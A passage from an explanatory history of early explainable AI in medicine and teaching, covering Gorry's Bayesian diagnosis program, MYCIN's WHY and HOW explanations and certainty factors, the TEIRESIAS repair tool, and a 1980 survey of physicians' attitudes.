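# Early explainable AI in medicine and education, and its relation to explanations of deep networks

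## Why were computer programs first asked to explain themselves?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of how computer programs can explain their answers to people. The term dates from the 2000s, but researchers in medicine and education began building programs that could answer questions about their own reasoning in about 1970. The medical programs advised doctors, who remained responsible for the patient. The teaching programs took students through a subject and were meant to address whatever they had not understood. In both fields, the wish for explanations grew out of dissatisfaction with earlier programs, although some of those had worked rather well.

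### Lessons written in advance

The first teaching programs, in the 1950s, followed the ideas of the psychologist B. F. Skinner. *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Nwana, 1990) describes how the computer showed a course as a series of screens called frames, most of which ended in a very simple question, such as a sentence with a word missing. The student answered, learned at once whether the answer was right, and then got the next frame either way. Skinner held that students should not make mistakes at all, and if a course prevents mistakes, the program has no need to choose the next frame based on the answers. Students did make mistakes, but they all still got the same material in the same order.

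In 1959 Norman Crowder proposed lessons in which the student's answer determined the next screen. These "branching" programs could comment on a mistake and send the student back to an earlier screen. *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction for Medical Diagnosis* (Clancey, Shortliffe and Buchanan, 1979) points out that whoever wrote the course had to foresee each wrong answer, guess the misunderstanding behind it and write a remedy. Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. A branching lesson can respond with a screen on common denominators if a teacher guessed that pupils would add the numerators and add the denominators. A pupil who wants to know why the denominators have to match will get an answer only if the teacher wrote one.

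By the late 1960s some arithmetic programs could make up problems and solve them, so nobody had to store the exercises. But the first version of one such program, from Leeds, estimated what a student knew using only a single whole number, and Nwana cites a complaint that no program of this kind could answer a student's serious questions about why and how one does the task.

Feurzeig and Papert (1969), in *CAI Problems and Prospects*, observed that a computer giving drills need not be intelligent, "only useful", and asked whether it could become an intelligent teacher. Carbonell (1970), who worked at the same Massachusetts research firm as Feurzeig, was harsher, arguing that a printed book might do as well when the teaching sequence is that simple. His alternative was SCHOLAR, a program that composed its questions and replies from stored knowledge of the subject. Carbonell was promoting a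 replacement for the early programs, as were Clancey and colleagues when they called them electronic "page-turners", but their basic point holds despite this bias. A prewritten lesson may contain many good explanations, but they are all a teacher's, and the program does no reasoning that a student could question.

### Diagnosis by calculation

Medical programs, by contrast, reasoned numerically but offered almost nothing in words. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, list the techniques of the 1960s as flow charts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis, a method for choosing between actions based on the probability and value of each outcome.

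G. Anthony Gorry's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is a good specimen, and the one that matters most here. Gorry (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making Project*, describes its three parts. One stored medical experience as numbers: how probable each sign is in each disease, and how bad each test, treatment and outcome is on a common scale that covers pain, money and risk. Another part applied Bayes' rule, by which

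P(disease | findings) is proportional to P(findings | disease) × P(disease),

so that each new finding shifted the probability of every disease on the list. The last part decided what to do next. It first worked out the expected risk of the best treatment available now. Then, for each possible test, it computed

cost of the test + the sum, over its possible results, of P(result) × (expected risk of the best treatment given that result).

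The program recommended a test if it brought the total below the risk of treating at once. Suppose treating at once carries an expected risk of 10. A test adds 2 to the total and has an even chance of coming out positive, leaving a risk of 3 if positive and 5 if negative. The total is 2 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 6, which is below 10, so the test is worth doing. The program repeated this calculation after every result.

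In a session on congenital heart disease that Gorry prints, the user types in plain English that the patient is about 65 and not blue from lack of oxygen, and asks for the three most probable diseases. The program replies with three numbered diseases, starting with "disease 2" at .68, and the user has to ask separately which diseases the numbers stand for. After two heart murmurs and an electrical reading, the probability of disease 5 rises from .03 to .71, and the program recommends it as the diagnosis. The user can get probabilities, names and the next test to perform, but never asks for a reason during the session.

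The program performed at the level of experts on bone tumours and congenital heart disease. For acute renal failure, the sudden loss of kidney function, Gorry's group took the numbers from specialists' judgments, using imaginary gambles to find out how bad they thought each outcome was. Betaque and Gorry (1971) report in *Automating Judgmental Decision Making for a Serious Medical Problem* that the program then made the same decisions as experts in about 90 per cent of cases. When Gorry gave it one specialist's numbers, its decisions matched that specialist's more closely than a second specialist's did.

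Programs of this kind did not always do so well in ordinary hospitals. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, compared a Bayesian program for acute abdominal pain with clinicians over 6,962 Scottish cases. The program was right in 48 to 59 per cent of cases and the clinicians in 65 per cent. This comparison does not show whether clinicians do better with the program's help. A second complaint was about the form of the answer. Kulikowski, in *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Medical Consultation*, called the statistical and pattern-recognition methods a "black box" approach, in which the patient's findings went in and a score came out that was the sole basis for ranking the diagnoses.

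### Gorry's case for explanation

Gorry criticized his own result of 90 per cent, first in the working paper of June 1972 and then in a 1973 article. He wrote that the evaluations were "strongly biased in favor of the program". The program had only fifteen kidney diseases to choose from, with rigid definitions and a short list of tests and treatments, so a plain search through the possibilities was bound to do well.

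The program's failures bothered Gorry more. One patient had acute glomerulonephritis, an inflammation of the kidney's filters, together with severe high blood pressure, which seldom accompanies it. The program made the correct diagnosis and chose the same treatment for it as the physicians, but unlike them it did not treat the blood pressure. Another difficulty was blood in the urine, which is an important sign of kidney disease but means little in a patient with a catheter, since the catheter usually causes it. Each gap was easy to fix, but Gorry worried about how many more there were and who would fix them. A specialist who saw the program make a mistake could not simply tell it about catheters. Someone had to adjust the probabilities until the program reached the right conclusion, or rewrite the code.

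Gorry spent several months questioning two leading kidney specialists. Much of the knowledge they used in practice consisted of rules of thumb, such as considering a particular diagnosis if one finding was present and another was absent. They could state these rules clearly, but they could list only some of them in advance. Many others came out when the specialists noticed a mistake by Gorry or his program.

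If experts supply much of their knowledge as corrections, they must be able to see what needs correcting, and they cannot see that from a probability of .68. Gorry concluded that if experts were to use and improve a program directly, it "must be able to explain the reasons for its actions" in terms physicians understand. It had to show the steps of a deduction and the facts behind them so that the expert could change any that were mistaken. The expert also had to be able to look up what information the program contained on a given subject. Because the program's knowledge would always have gaps, Gorry wanted it to offer suggestions, along with their assumptions, rather than pronouncements.

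This is slight evidence, since it rests on two specialists and one researcher's frustration with his own code, and Gorry did not test whether explanations would help experts find errors. The old program was also partly transparent. Every number in it had a meaning that an expert could understand, such as how often a sign occurs in a disease, and a programmer could have made it print the findings that had changed a probability most. But it had no way to represent the kind of thing experts wanted to say.

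Even so, the argument was influential. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the developers of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on infections, recall the 1973 article as a landmark. Gorry had written about the experts who build and repair a program, but the Stanford group thought that ordinary physicians would also need explanations before they accepted its advice. They found this "immediately intuitive" and did not check it with a survey until years later.

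### What an expert system does

Gorry's next prototype accepted advice from specialists in IF-THEN form, and programs of that design soon became known as expert systems. An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying knowledge written down from human experts. Its designers store the facts and rules in a knowledge base, separate from the program that applies them. Each rule, called a production rule, is an IF-THEN statement that links conditions to a conclusion or an action. Here is an invented knowledge base for the owner of a sick houseplant.

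1. IF the roots are rotting, THEN repot the plant.
2. IF the soil is waterlogged and the leaves are yellow, THEN the roots are rotting.
3. IF the pot has no drainage hole and the owner waters it daily, THEN the soil is waterlogged.

Many expert systems worked by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for rules and facts that could establish it. The goal here is to find out whether to repot the plant. Rule 1 recommends repotting if the roots are rotting. Rule 2 can establish that they are, but it requires waterlogged soil, which rule 3 can establish. No rule determines whether the pot has a drainage hole, so the program asks the owner. It does not have one, and the owner waters daily, so rule 3 succeeds. The program then returns to rule 2 and asks about the leaves. They are yellow, so rule 2 succeeds, then rule 1, and the program advises the owner to repot.

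The program can keep a record, called a reasoning trace, of which rules it tried and in what order, what it asked, what the owner replied, and which rules succeeded. Keeping the trace takes almost no extra work. Because people wrote the rules, people can also read the trace once someone has put it into English.

### Three questions in one word

The owner of the plant might say "why?" at several moments and want something different each time.

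When the program asks about the drainage hole, the owner may want to know why it is asking. The program can answer by reading the trace upwards, from the question to the goal. The hole bears on whether the soil is waterlogged, which bears on whether the roots are rotting, which determines whether to repot the plant.

After the program gives its advice, the owner may be asking how it concluded that the roots are rotting. To answer, the program reads the trace downwards. Rule 2 applied because the owner said the leaves are yellow and the program had already concluded from rule 3 that the soil is waterlogged.

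Or the owner may be asking why rule 2 is correct, that is, why wet soil and yellow leaves suggest rotting roots. Water fills the air spaces in the soil, so the roots get too little oxygen, die and decay. None of this is in the knowledge base or the trace, and the program gives the same advice without it. This kind of answer is a justification, which gives a reason why a rule is correct rather than reporting that the program used it.

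MYCIN had commands for the first two requests, but it lacked the reasons behind its rules, which its developers later called "support knowledge". Schwartz and colleagues make the same criticism of rule-based systems in general, saying that rules capture the "surface behavior" of experts but leave out their reasons. The omission did little harm for Gorry's purpose, since a kidney specialist who sees a faulty rule already knows the medicine needed to judge it. A student lacks that knowledge and may learn a rule without understanding it, as a pupil can learn to divide fractions by turning the second one upside down and multiplying without knowing why the method works.

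Even a request for the steps is hard to meet with a deep network, a many-layered model whose behaviour is set by numerical weights learned from data. Nobody writes its rules. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) describes what such a network has learned as mostly "distributed", meaning spread over many parts that work at once. One can print every weight and intermediate value without finding a statement about drainage holes.

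### From 1970 to the present

- 1970: Carbonell describes SCHOLAR.
- 1973: Gorry publishes his argument for explanation. The first journal article on MYCIN appears, with rudimentary explanations.
- 1975: A second article on MYCIN makes explanation one of its main topics.
- 1979: Clancey and colleagues present GUIDON, which teaches diagnosis using MYCIN's rules.
- 1983: William Swartout publishes XPLAIN, a system that both creates advice programs and explains them.
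- Mid-1980s: Interest in expert systems fades, and work on explanation fades with it. Statisticians publish methods that learn readable models from data, among them decision trees (1984). In 1986 a paper on training networks by backpropagation, a way of adjusting weights to reduce errors, reopens the path to deep networks.
- 2012: A deep network called AlexNet beats its competitors by a wide margin in an image-recognition contest. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treats this as the moment when engineers accepted models whose inner layers nobody had designed to be understood.
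- 2016: The European Union adopts its General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.
- 2020s: Large networks that generate text and images come into wide use, and how they work becomes a central question for research on explanation.

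## How did MYCIN explain its advice?

Physicians often have to choose an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium causing an infection, and the Stanford group built MYCIN for this situation. At that stage, physicians have only a few clues, such as the organism's shape and how it takes a dye. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) collected the developers' papers in *Rule-Based Expert Systems*, which is the main record of how the program worked.

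Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, breaks the task into four decisions: which organisms are causing significant disease, what they are likely to be, which drugs might work against them, and which of those drugs to choose. A single "goal rule" covered all four. It recommended treatment if the patient had an organism that required it, and a consultation was an attempt to apply this rule by backward chaining.

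Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes a consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood that the laboratory has not yet identified. After about fifty questions, the program lists four organisms that treatment should cover and recommends one drug for all four, gentamicin, at 119 milligrams every eight hours for ten days. It also advises changing the dose if the patient's kidneys fail.

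MYCIN based such advice on about 200 rules in 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the developers retired MYCIN's knowledge of infections in 1978 without ever having tried the program on hospital wards. The conversations below are therefore demonstrations of what the program could do, which the developers chose to print, and not records of how physicians used it.

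### A command that printed the current rule

MYCIN's first explanations were a by-product of debugging. The program asked a question when a rule required the answer, so Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the rule in LISP, the project's programming language. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, people at the group's weekly meetings remarked that displaying the rule in English would give a physician at least part of the reason for the question. In 1973, the program could explain nothing beyond which rule had prompted a question.

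MYCIN generated its English sentences from its rules, so nobody had to write them one by one. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a library of 60 primitives, the small functions from which the project built all its rules. Rule 009, for example, concludes that a round bacterium with a negative gram stain is probably *Neisseria*. The gram stain is a dye test that sorts most bacteria into positive and negative. The rule's first condition is (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG). The primitive SAME checks whether the organism under discussion (CNTXT) has a stain (GRAM) that is negative (GRAMNEG). The second condition tests the shape in the same way. The action is (CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800), where 800 stands for a strength of .8.

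Each primitive had an English template with blanks, and each medical term had a phrase to fill them. The program used these to translate the first condition into a statement that the gram stain of the organism is "gramneg". It also translated a rule's strength into words, using "strongly suggestive evidence" for .8 or more and "weakly suggestive evidence" for less than .4. Shortliffe admits that the English could be "somewhat stilted", and physicians had to get used to phrases like "air conformation", which covers an organism's need for oxygen and its pattern of growth.

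The explanations were clumsy, but an expert could add a rule without anyone writing a description of it, provided that the rule used the standard primitives. The explanation of Rule 037, which sorts bacteria into families, changed when the rule did. The version in Shortliffe's chapter does not mention where the patient caught the infection, while the version in Scott and colleagues' dialogue makes that a condition.

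The primitive functions also had templates that recorded what each of their positions held. For example, the third position after CONCLUDE held the value concluded. The templates let the program search its own rules. To find every rule that might identify *Neisseria*, it took a stored list of the rules about identity and kept those with NEISSERIA in the third position.

### WHY climbs and HOW descends

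The RULE command showed which rule had prompted the question but not why the program was trying that rule. Randall Davis, who joined the project soon afterwards, replaced it with WHY, which a user could repeat to move up the chain of goals. He also added HOW, which went down the branches.

Both commands depended on the history tree, a reasoning trace that the program built as it ran. Each node was a goal, such as finding out the organism's identity. The node recorded whether the program had asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and which condition had stopped each rule that failed. As backward chaining set up new goals, the program placed each one a level below the goal it served. Scott and colleagues print a piece of such a tree:

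- Identity of the organism: the program asked question 7, then tried Rule 009, which failed, and Rule 003, which succeeded.
  - Gram stain: the program asked question 11. No rules bear on it.
  - Category, meaning the family of bacteria: Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Caught in hospital or not: the program asked question 15. No rules bear on it.

(The printed tree gives the stain as the reason for Rule 009's failure. That is apparently a slip, since the accompanying dialogue has the stain negative, as the rule requires. The organism is a rod, so it fails the condition about shape.)

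The dialogue starts at the bottom of this tree with question 15, in which MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The user types WHY instead of answering. Because "why" can mean several things, the program first prints its interpretation, which is that the user wants to know why it matters where the infection began. It then gives the goal one level up, to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists the conditions that already hold: the stain is negative, the shape is a rod, and the organism is facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The second part says that if the patient did *not* acquire the infection in hospital, which is still unknown, there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule also lends a little support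 (.1) to another bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but the program prints that conclusion last because it has no bearing on the current goal.

The user types WHY again, and the program moves up to Rule 003. It needs the category to identify the organism. The blood sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, so if the organism matches a member of the family in its need for oxygen and its growth, there is strong evidence (.9) that it is that member.

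The program numbered every condition in these answers, which let the user ask about a particular one. The user could type HOW 1.3 to ask how the program had established that the organism was facultative. The program answered that Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). If the user typed HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, the program printed "You said so" with the number of the question, because the user had supplied that fact and there was no further reasoning to explain.

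A longer example in van Melle's chapter shows how a question about a laboratory detail can bear on whether to treat the patient at all. MYCIN asks whether the laboratory added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. The user asks WHY three times in a row, and the answers lead first to whether the organism is a contaminant (a stray bacterium that is not making the patient ill), then to whether it is causing significant disease, and finally to which organisms require therapy, which is the first condition of the goal rule.

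Users could also ask HOW about a condition that MYCIN had not yet settled, and the program then retrieved the rules it was going to try.

### Questions in the user's own words

Scott and colleagues call the part of the program that handled WHY and HOW the reasoning status checker. It worked only during a consultation and dealt only with the current line of reasoning. The other part, the general question answerer, took typed English questions both during a consultation and afterward. Shortliffe wrote its first version for his dissertation. He had taken a course in computational linguistics and judged that real language understanding was too large a job to do on the side, so he had the program look for keywords instead. Carlisle Scott expanded the question answerer as her master's project.

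The method was crude and relied on the subject being narrow. Suppose the user asks when the program decides that an organism is a contaminant. The program first uses a dictionary of about 1,400 words to reduce each word to a standard form. It then compares the question with about 50 patterns to identify its type, in this case a request for rules. Next, it scores the remaining words for the medical properties they might refer to, and "contaminant" scores highest by a wide margin. Finally, a "specialist", a routine that handles one type of question, finds the ten rules that draw conclusions about contaminants and lets the user choose which to see.

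Some answers described patterns across several rules. When a user asked how the program recognises *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it replied that rules with this conclusion generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape, and that the last two tend to occur together. It then listed five such rules. The program drew the generalisation from summaries it compiled automatically from its rules.

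If a question named a particular organism, such as ORGANISM-1, the program treated it as a question about the current case and consulted the history tree. This allowed users to ask why something had *not* happened. For example, a user asks why MYCIN did not identify the organism as streptococcus. The specialist searches for all the rules that could have led to that identification and finds one, Rule 033. It then checks the history and finds that the program never tried the rule, because the rule requires a round organism and the program had already recorded that condition as false. The user asks why the organism is not round and learns that it is definitely a rod, which excludes every other shape.

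A rule could also go unused for other reasons, and the specialists could explain each one. Sometimes the program had no reason to pursue the goal that the rule served, or had already determined the answer with certainty. In one case, using Rule 112 would have made the reasoning circular. The program was looking for the organism's identity, which led through three other rules to the organism's category, but Rule 112 needs the identity to determine the category. The program offered to print this circular chain of reasoning.

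These answers are more useful than a list of the rules that succeeded, since a physician who favours a different diagnosis wants to know what counted against it. But they are incomplete, because the program stopped checking a rule at the first condition that failed, and the tree recorded only that condition. A user who learned that Rule 033 failed because of the organism's shape could not infer that the rule would have succeeded if the organism had been round.

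### How sure was the program?

Most of the rules were uncertain. The experts who supplied them used phrases such as "lends credence to", and the developers wanted to express this uncertainty as a number. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how they began with probabilities and gradually replaced them with certainty factors. A certainty factor runs from -1, when the evidence has disproved a conclusion, through 0, when there is no evidence or the evidence for and against is balanced, to 1, when the conclusion is definite.

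To calculate how certain a rule's conclusion is, MYCIN takes the certainty of the rule's least certain condition and multiplies it by the strength that the expert gave the rule. In Shortliffe's example, a rule requires a negative stain (certainty 1.0), a rod shape (.8) and an organism that lives in oxygen (.6). The lowest certainty is .6, so if the rule has a strength of .8, the conclusion gets a certainty of .6 × .8 = .48.

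The third step applies when two rules support the same conclusion. If one contributes *x* and the other *y*, and both are positive, the result is

x + y(1 - x).

Suppose one rule gives .8 and another .4. The first leaves a gap of .2 below certainty, and the second closes .4 of that gap, so the total is .8 + .4 × .2 = .88. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total stays below 1 unless a rule gives 1 by itself.

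When a user asked how MYCIN knew that an organism was *E. coli*, the program printed the running total of certainty after each rule. A reader can work backwards through the formula for combining certainties to find how much each piece of evidence contributed.

| Source of evidence | Contribution (worked out) | Total (as printed) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own tentative answer | .30 | .30 |
| Rule 021 | .24 | .47 |
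| Rule 084 | .15 | .55 |
| Rule 003 | .42 | .74 |

Rule 003 was considerably stronger evidence than the other rules, but this isn't obvious from the printed totals. It was applied last, when the total had less room to rise, so its increase (.19) was close to that of Rule 021 (.17).

The certainty factor of .74 is hard to interpret. It is not a probability, and MYCIN had users enter their own confidence as a whole number from -10 to 10, partly to discourage that comparison. In Shortliffe's theory, the certainty factors for rival identities of one organism cannot add up to more than 1. In the answer that Scott and colleagues print, *E. coli* has .74, *Bacteroides* .7 and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* .4, and the factors for all eight candidates add up to about 2.5. This total exceeds the theory's limit, although the ranking may still have been sensible.

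The developers also knew that many weak rules soon add up to near certainty. Ten rules of .3 each, for example, give .97. A worse problem was that one contrary rule could outweigh many favourable ones. The program originally kept separate totals for and against a conclusion and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules might reach .999, but a single contrary rule of .8 would reduce the result to .199, and the program treated anything at or below .2 as too weak to use. From about 1977 it divided the difference by 1 minus the smaller total, which in this example gives .199/.2, or about .99.

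The developers kept the scheme because the program's decisions were good and MYCIN had to cover a group of likely organisms rather than choose one. They conceded to J. Barclay Adams, who had analysed the scheme's assumptions, that it might fail in fields that need one best answer. Heckerman and Shortliffe later reviewed its limits in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks, a similar representation based on probability theory.

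### Explanations as a repair tool

Gorry had wanted explanations so that experts could correct a program themselves. Davis built TEIRESIAS for this purpose, with WHY and HOW as the starting point. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a complete session from December 1975.

MYCIN has just attributed an infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria, *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*, are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the errors and starts with *Pseudomonas*. It displays Rule 184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* because the organism's category was unknown and the organism was a facultative rod with a negative stain. The expert says the rule is correct but should not have succeeded here. Its first condition should have been false, because the program should have identified the category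 as Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS then displays the two rules that could have established this category, with a star beside the condition that kept each from applying. The expert finds both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied. The remaining possibility is that a rule is missing, so the system prompts the expert for one that would let it conclude Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

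The expert types the rule in English. TEIRESIAS misreads it, turning each line into two conditions, but it translates its version back into English, so the expert can see and correct the mistake. It then compares the rule with its summary of similar rules. Most rules about category that have conditions for the site of the culture and the type of infection also have one for where the organism entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggests adding that condition, and the expert agrees. Under the resulting Rule 383, an organism from a normally sterile site, in a patient with a primary blood infection that began in the gut, is probably one of the Enterobacteriaceae (.8). TEIRESIAS reruns the case with the saved answers. *Pseudomonas* disappears, and both missing bacteria appear, because another rule needed the category before it could apply.

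Davis describes the expert's job as "debugging reasoning rather than code". In the session, the expert never sees any LISP and judges one medical statement at a time. It is also much easier for the expert to say what is missing from a particular failed case than to say what the program ought to know about infections.

However, the session is weak evidence that physicians could repair the program. Davis had created the fault by deleting a working rule, and TEIRESIAS addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". The system was also built on the assumption that the rule interpreter was sound and that experts could follow it. Davis calls backward chaining intuitive even for non-programmers, but van Melle reports that experts new to the system often had trouble with it, although they soon learned. Van Melle adds that, in ordinary practice, the expert stated the rule in English and a programmer wrote the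 LISP.

### Why the explanations were faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. MYCIN's explanations were highly faithful because the translator produced the English version of each rule from the same LISP code that the interpreter executed. The conditions shown on the screen were therefore the ones the program had tested. The program also recorded each success and failure in the history tree as it happened, so no separate method was needed to estimate afterwards which rules had mattered.

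Printing MYCIN's rules was enough to explain its advice only if the rules contained the information that showed why the program acted, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) note in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*. The code for choosing drugs was at first ordinary LISP, so printing rules could not explain it, and William Clancey worked on moving it into a form that the explanation routines could use. Dose calculations needed separate explanations.

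The interpreter was another exception, because the explanation program could read rules but not the code that applied them. Programmers had written their own understanding of that code into the specialists, so an answer such as "the rule was never tried" was true only if that understanding matched the code. Shortliffe also mentions that MYCIN asked some basic questions early because physicians were annoyed when it did not. The rules would have needed those answers eventually, but no rule accounted for the timing.

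An explanation can also report a step correctly but in misleading words. In the penicillinase dialogue, the program lists as established that the identity of the organism is "known". When the user asks how, the reply shows that one rule had suggested a type of streptococcus with a certainty of .29. In MYCIN, "known" meant any certainty above .2. Few physicians would use the word that way, and users had to type HOW to see how low the certainty was.

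The certainty factors had a similar problem. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that most of them combine how likely a conclusion is with how dangerous it would be to miss. For example, MYCIN gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight in burned patients because the bacterium is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. The program reported the number it had used, but the word "evidence" did not indicate to users that the number partly reflected this danger.

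### Limits the developers admitted

Scott and colleagues concluded that a program with a small technical vocabulary could answer a wide range of questions without sophisticated language processing. They supported this with sample questions that the program had answered successfully, but did not report how many it failed to answer. In a series of small seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group reviewed cases in which MYCIN had answered users badly. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports what they found.

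Each question typed to MYCIN had to be complete, because the program did not connect it with the previous one. A physician who had just asked about ORGANISM-1 could not then ask "and why not streptococcus?" and had to name the organism again. MYCIN also could not compare two of its own conclusions. To learn whether two organisms were the same, the user had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

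MYCIN also misinterpreted users' questions. The group found simple questions that could mean four or five things, depending on what the user already knew, what had been learned about the patient and what had come up earlier in the consultation. MYCIN restated a WHY question before answering it, which exposed some of these misinterpretations but did not prevent them.

Both faults arose because MYCIN had no model of the user. If an infectious disease specialist and a first-year student each typed WHY at question 15, MYCIN showed them the same display of Rule 037.

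## What were the explanations for, and what did physicians want?

In 1977 Scott and colleagues gave three reasons for having a program explain itself: explanations made the program more credible, let non-experts learn from it, and helped experts check its reasoning and find what needed changing in the knowledge base. By 1984 the Stanford group had five purposes, which *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The chapter gives no way to tell whether an explanation has served its purpose, but one can work out a test for each.

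### Five purposes

The people who maintain a program and those who use it both need to know what its knowledge base contains and how it got from the patient's findings to its advice. MYCIN printed intermediate conclusions, such as the type of infection, without being asked, but it gave most explanations only in response to questions. One way to test whether a physician understands why MYCIN recommended a drug is to ask which new laboratory result would change the recommendation.

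MYCIN's RULE command was originally used for debugging, where the reader of an explanation is an expert or programmer who suspects a fault. Builders add knowledge a little at a time, and a new rule can interfere with old ones, so the explanation has to cover rules that failed or never ran as well as those that succeeded. Mitch Model, who used MYCIN as an example in his doctoral research, built tools that displayed different aspects of a program's activity in separate windows. Explanations for debugging are fairly easy to evaluate by counting the faults people find and timing how long they take to find them.

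A learner needs to know the reason for a rule as well as its steps, because the rule is hard to remember or adapt otherwise. The obvious way to test whether an explanation has taught this is to see if the learner can handle a new case without the program. The Stanford group also had a practical motive for teaching users: they expected people who felt they had learned something to come back. But people can feel they have learned something when they have not, so asking them is not enough.

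The chapter treats acceptance and persuasion as closely related. Acceptance is about whether people will use the program at all, and those who need convincing include managers who may never consult it themselves. The developers thought that people who had followed the program's reasoning on several test cases, and found it reasonable, would trust it on new ones. Showing that the advice changed with the patient also helped. Persuasion is about convincing the physician who has to act on a particular recommendation. One could measure acceptance by checking who still uses the program after a year, and persuasion by recording how often physicians change their plans after reading an explanation.

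### When an explanation persuades too well

An explanation that suits one purpose may not suit another. A user who typed HOW and found that a "known" organism had been identified with a certainty of .29 had learned something useful for repairing MYCIN, but was unlikely to trust it more. A student may want a page on why a rule holds, while a busy physician wants one line.

The more serious conflict is between persuading physicians and helping them catch mistakes. In Davis's TEIRESIAS session, the rule that led to the wrong conclusion, *Pseudomonas*, was correct. The expert traced the error to a missing rule only because he already knew the answer was wrong. A physician who knew less about infections would have seen a sensible rule applied to accurate findings, and might well have accepted the conclusion.

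Suppose a program is right in 80 cases out of 100, and without explanations physicians follow its advice 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They then follow 56 correct recommendations and 14 wrong ones. Explanations that merely persuade might raise the rate to 90 per cent for both, so that physicians follow 72 correct recommendations and 18 wrong ones. Explanations that help physicians judge the advice might lead them to follow 90 per cent of the correct recommendations but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, or 72 and 6. A study that measured only how often physicians agreed with the program would rate the persuasive explanations higher, by 90 cases to 78, even though they led physicians to follow three times as many wrong recommendations.

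### The argument from responsibility

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* also argues that physicians need explanations whether or not they like them. Physicians are morally and legally responsible for the consequences of their actions, even when they use a program. They should therefore understand a recommendation and its basis well enough to accept responsibility for acting on it. The chapter concludes that they must understand why the advice is appropriate, and "sometimes be persuaded" that it is.

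Responsibility may not require understanding, because physicians responsibly use many things that nobody fully understands. Rennels and Miller (1988), in *Artificial Intelligence Research in Anesthesia and Intensive Care*, point out that drugs and techniques often come into use long before anyone understands how they work. A physician who prescribes such a drug relies on studies of how patients fared. If trials showed that patients did better when their physicians followed a program, a physician could rely on it in much the same way.

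MYCIN had not been tested in such trials. Even a good record would only show how well the program did on patients in general, and this patient might be an exception, like the one in Gorry's example who has blood in the urine because of a catheter. The argument therefore works best for explanations that help a physician notice exceptions. MYCIN's explanations could do this up to a point. A physician with no special knowledge of infections could not tell whether .8 was the right strength for a rule, but could see that the program had used a wrong fact about the patient or had left out the catheter.

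The argument does much less for persuasion. A physician who makes a mistake because of a convincing explanation is still responsible for it.

### A survey of 146 physicians

Through the 1970s, the Stanford group relied on intuition to judge whether physicians wanted explanations. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, they were convinced that physicians had rejected statistical programs largely because the programs lacked explanations. They could not prove this without controlled studies in a clinic. In 1980 they sent out a questionnaire instead.

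Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed two groups of physicians. The first had registered for a Stanford course at which researchers who built medical advice programs were going to present their work. Before the course began, 85 of them (about 90 per cent) filled in the questionnaire. The second group came from a random sample of 149 physicians who were on Stanford's medical faculty or practised nearby and had ties to it. None of them had signed up for the course, and 61 (41 per cent) replied. The two groups total 146 physicians. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the number as 200, but even with the 29 non-physicians from the course who also replied, the survey had only 175 respondents.

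One part of the questionnaire listed 15 things an advice program should do or be. Physicians rated their agreement with each from -2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| An advice program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | .99 |
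| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | .85 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | .84 |
| show common sense | .75 |
| simulate physicians' thinking | .64 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | .46 |
| take little effort to learn or use | .35 |
| respond to speech without requiring typing | .26 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | .26 |
| greatly reduce the technical knowledge physicians must learn | -.08 |
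| never make an error in planning treatment | -.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | -.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | -.80 |

Explanation came first by a margin that is hard to put down to chance in a sample of this size. (Teach and Shortliffe's text puts the program's grasp of its own knowledge second, but in their table that place goes to portability.)

Other parts of the questionnaire suggest that these physicians wanted an assistant, since they were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their work. They did not expect to lose their standing or their specialist colleagues, but they thought it somewhat likely that patients would blame the program for errors in treatment.

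### What the ratings can show

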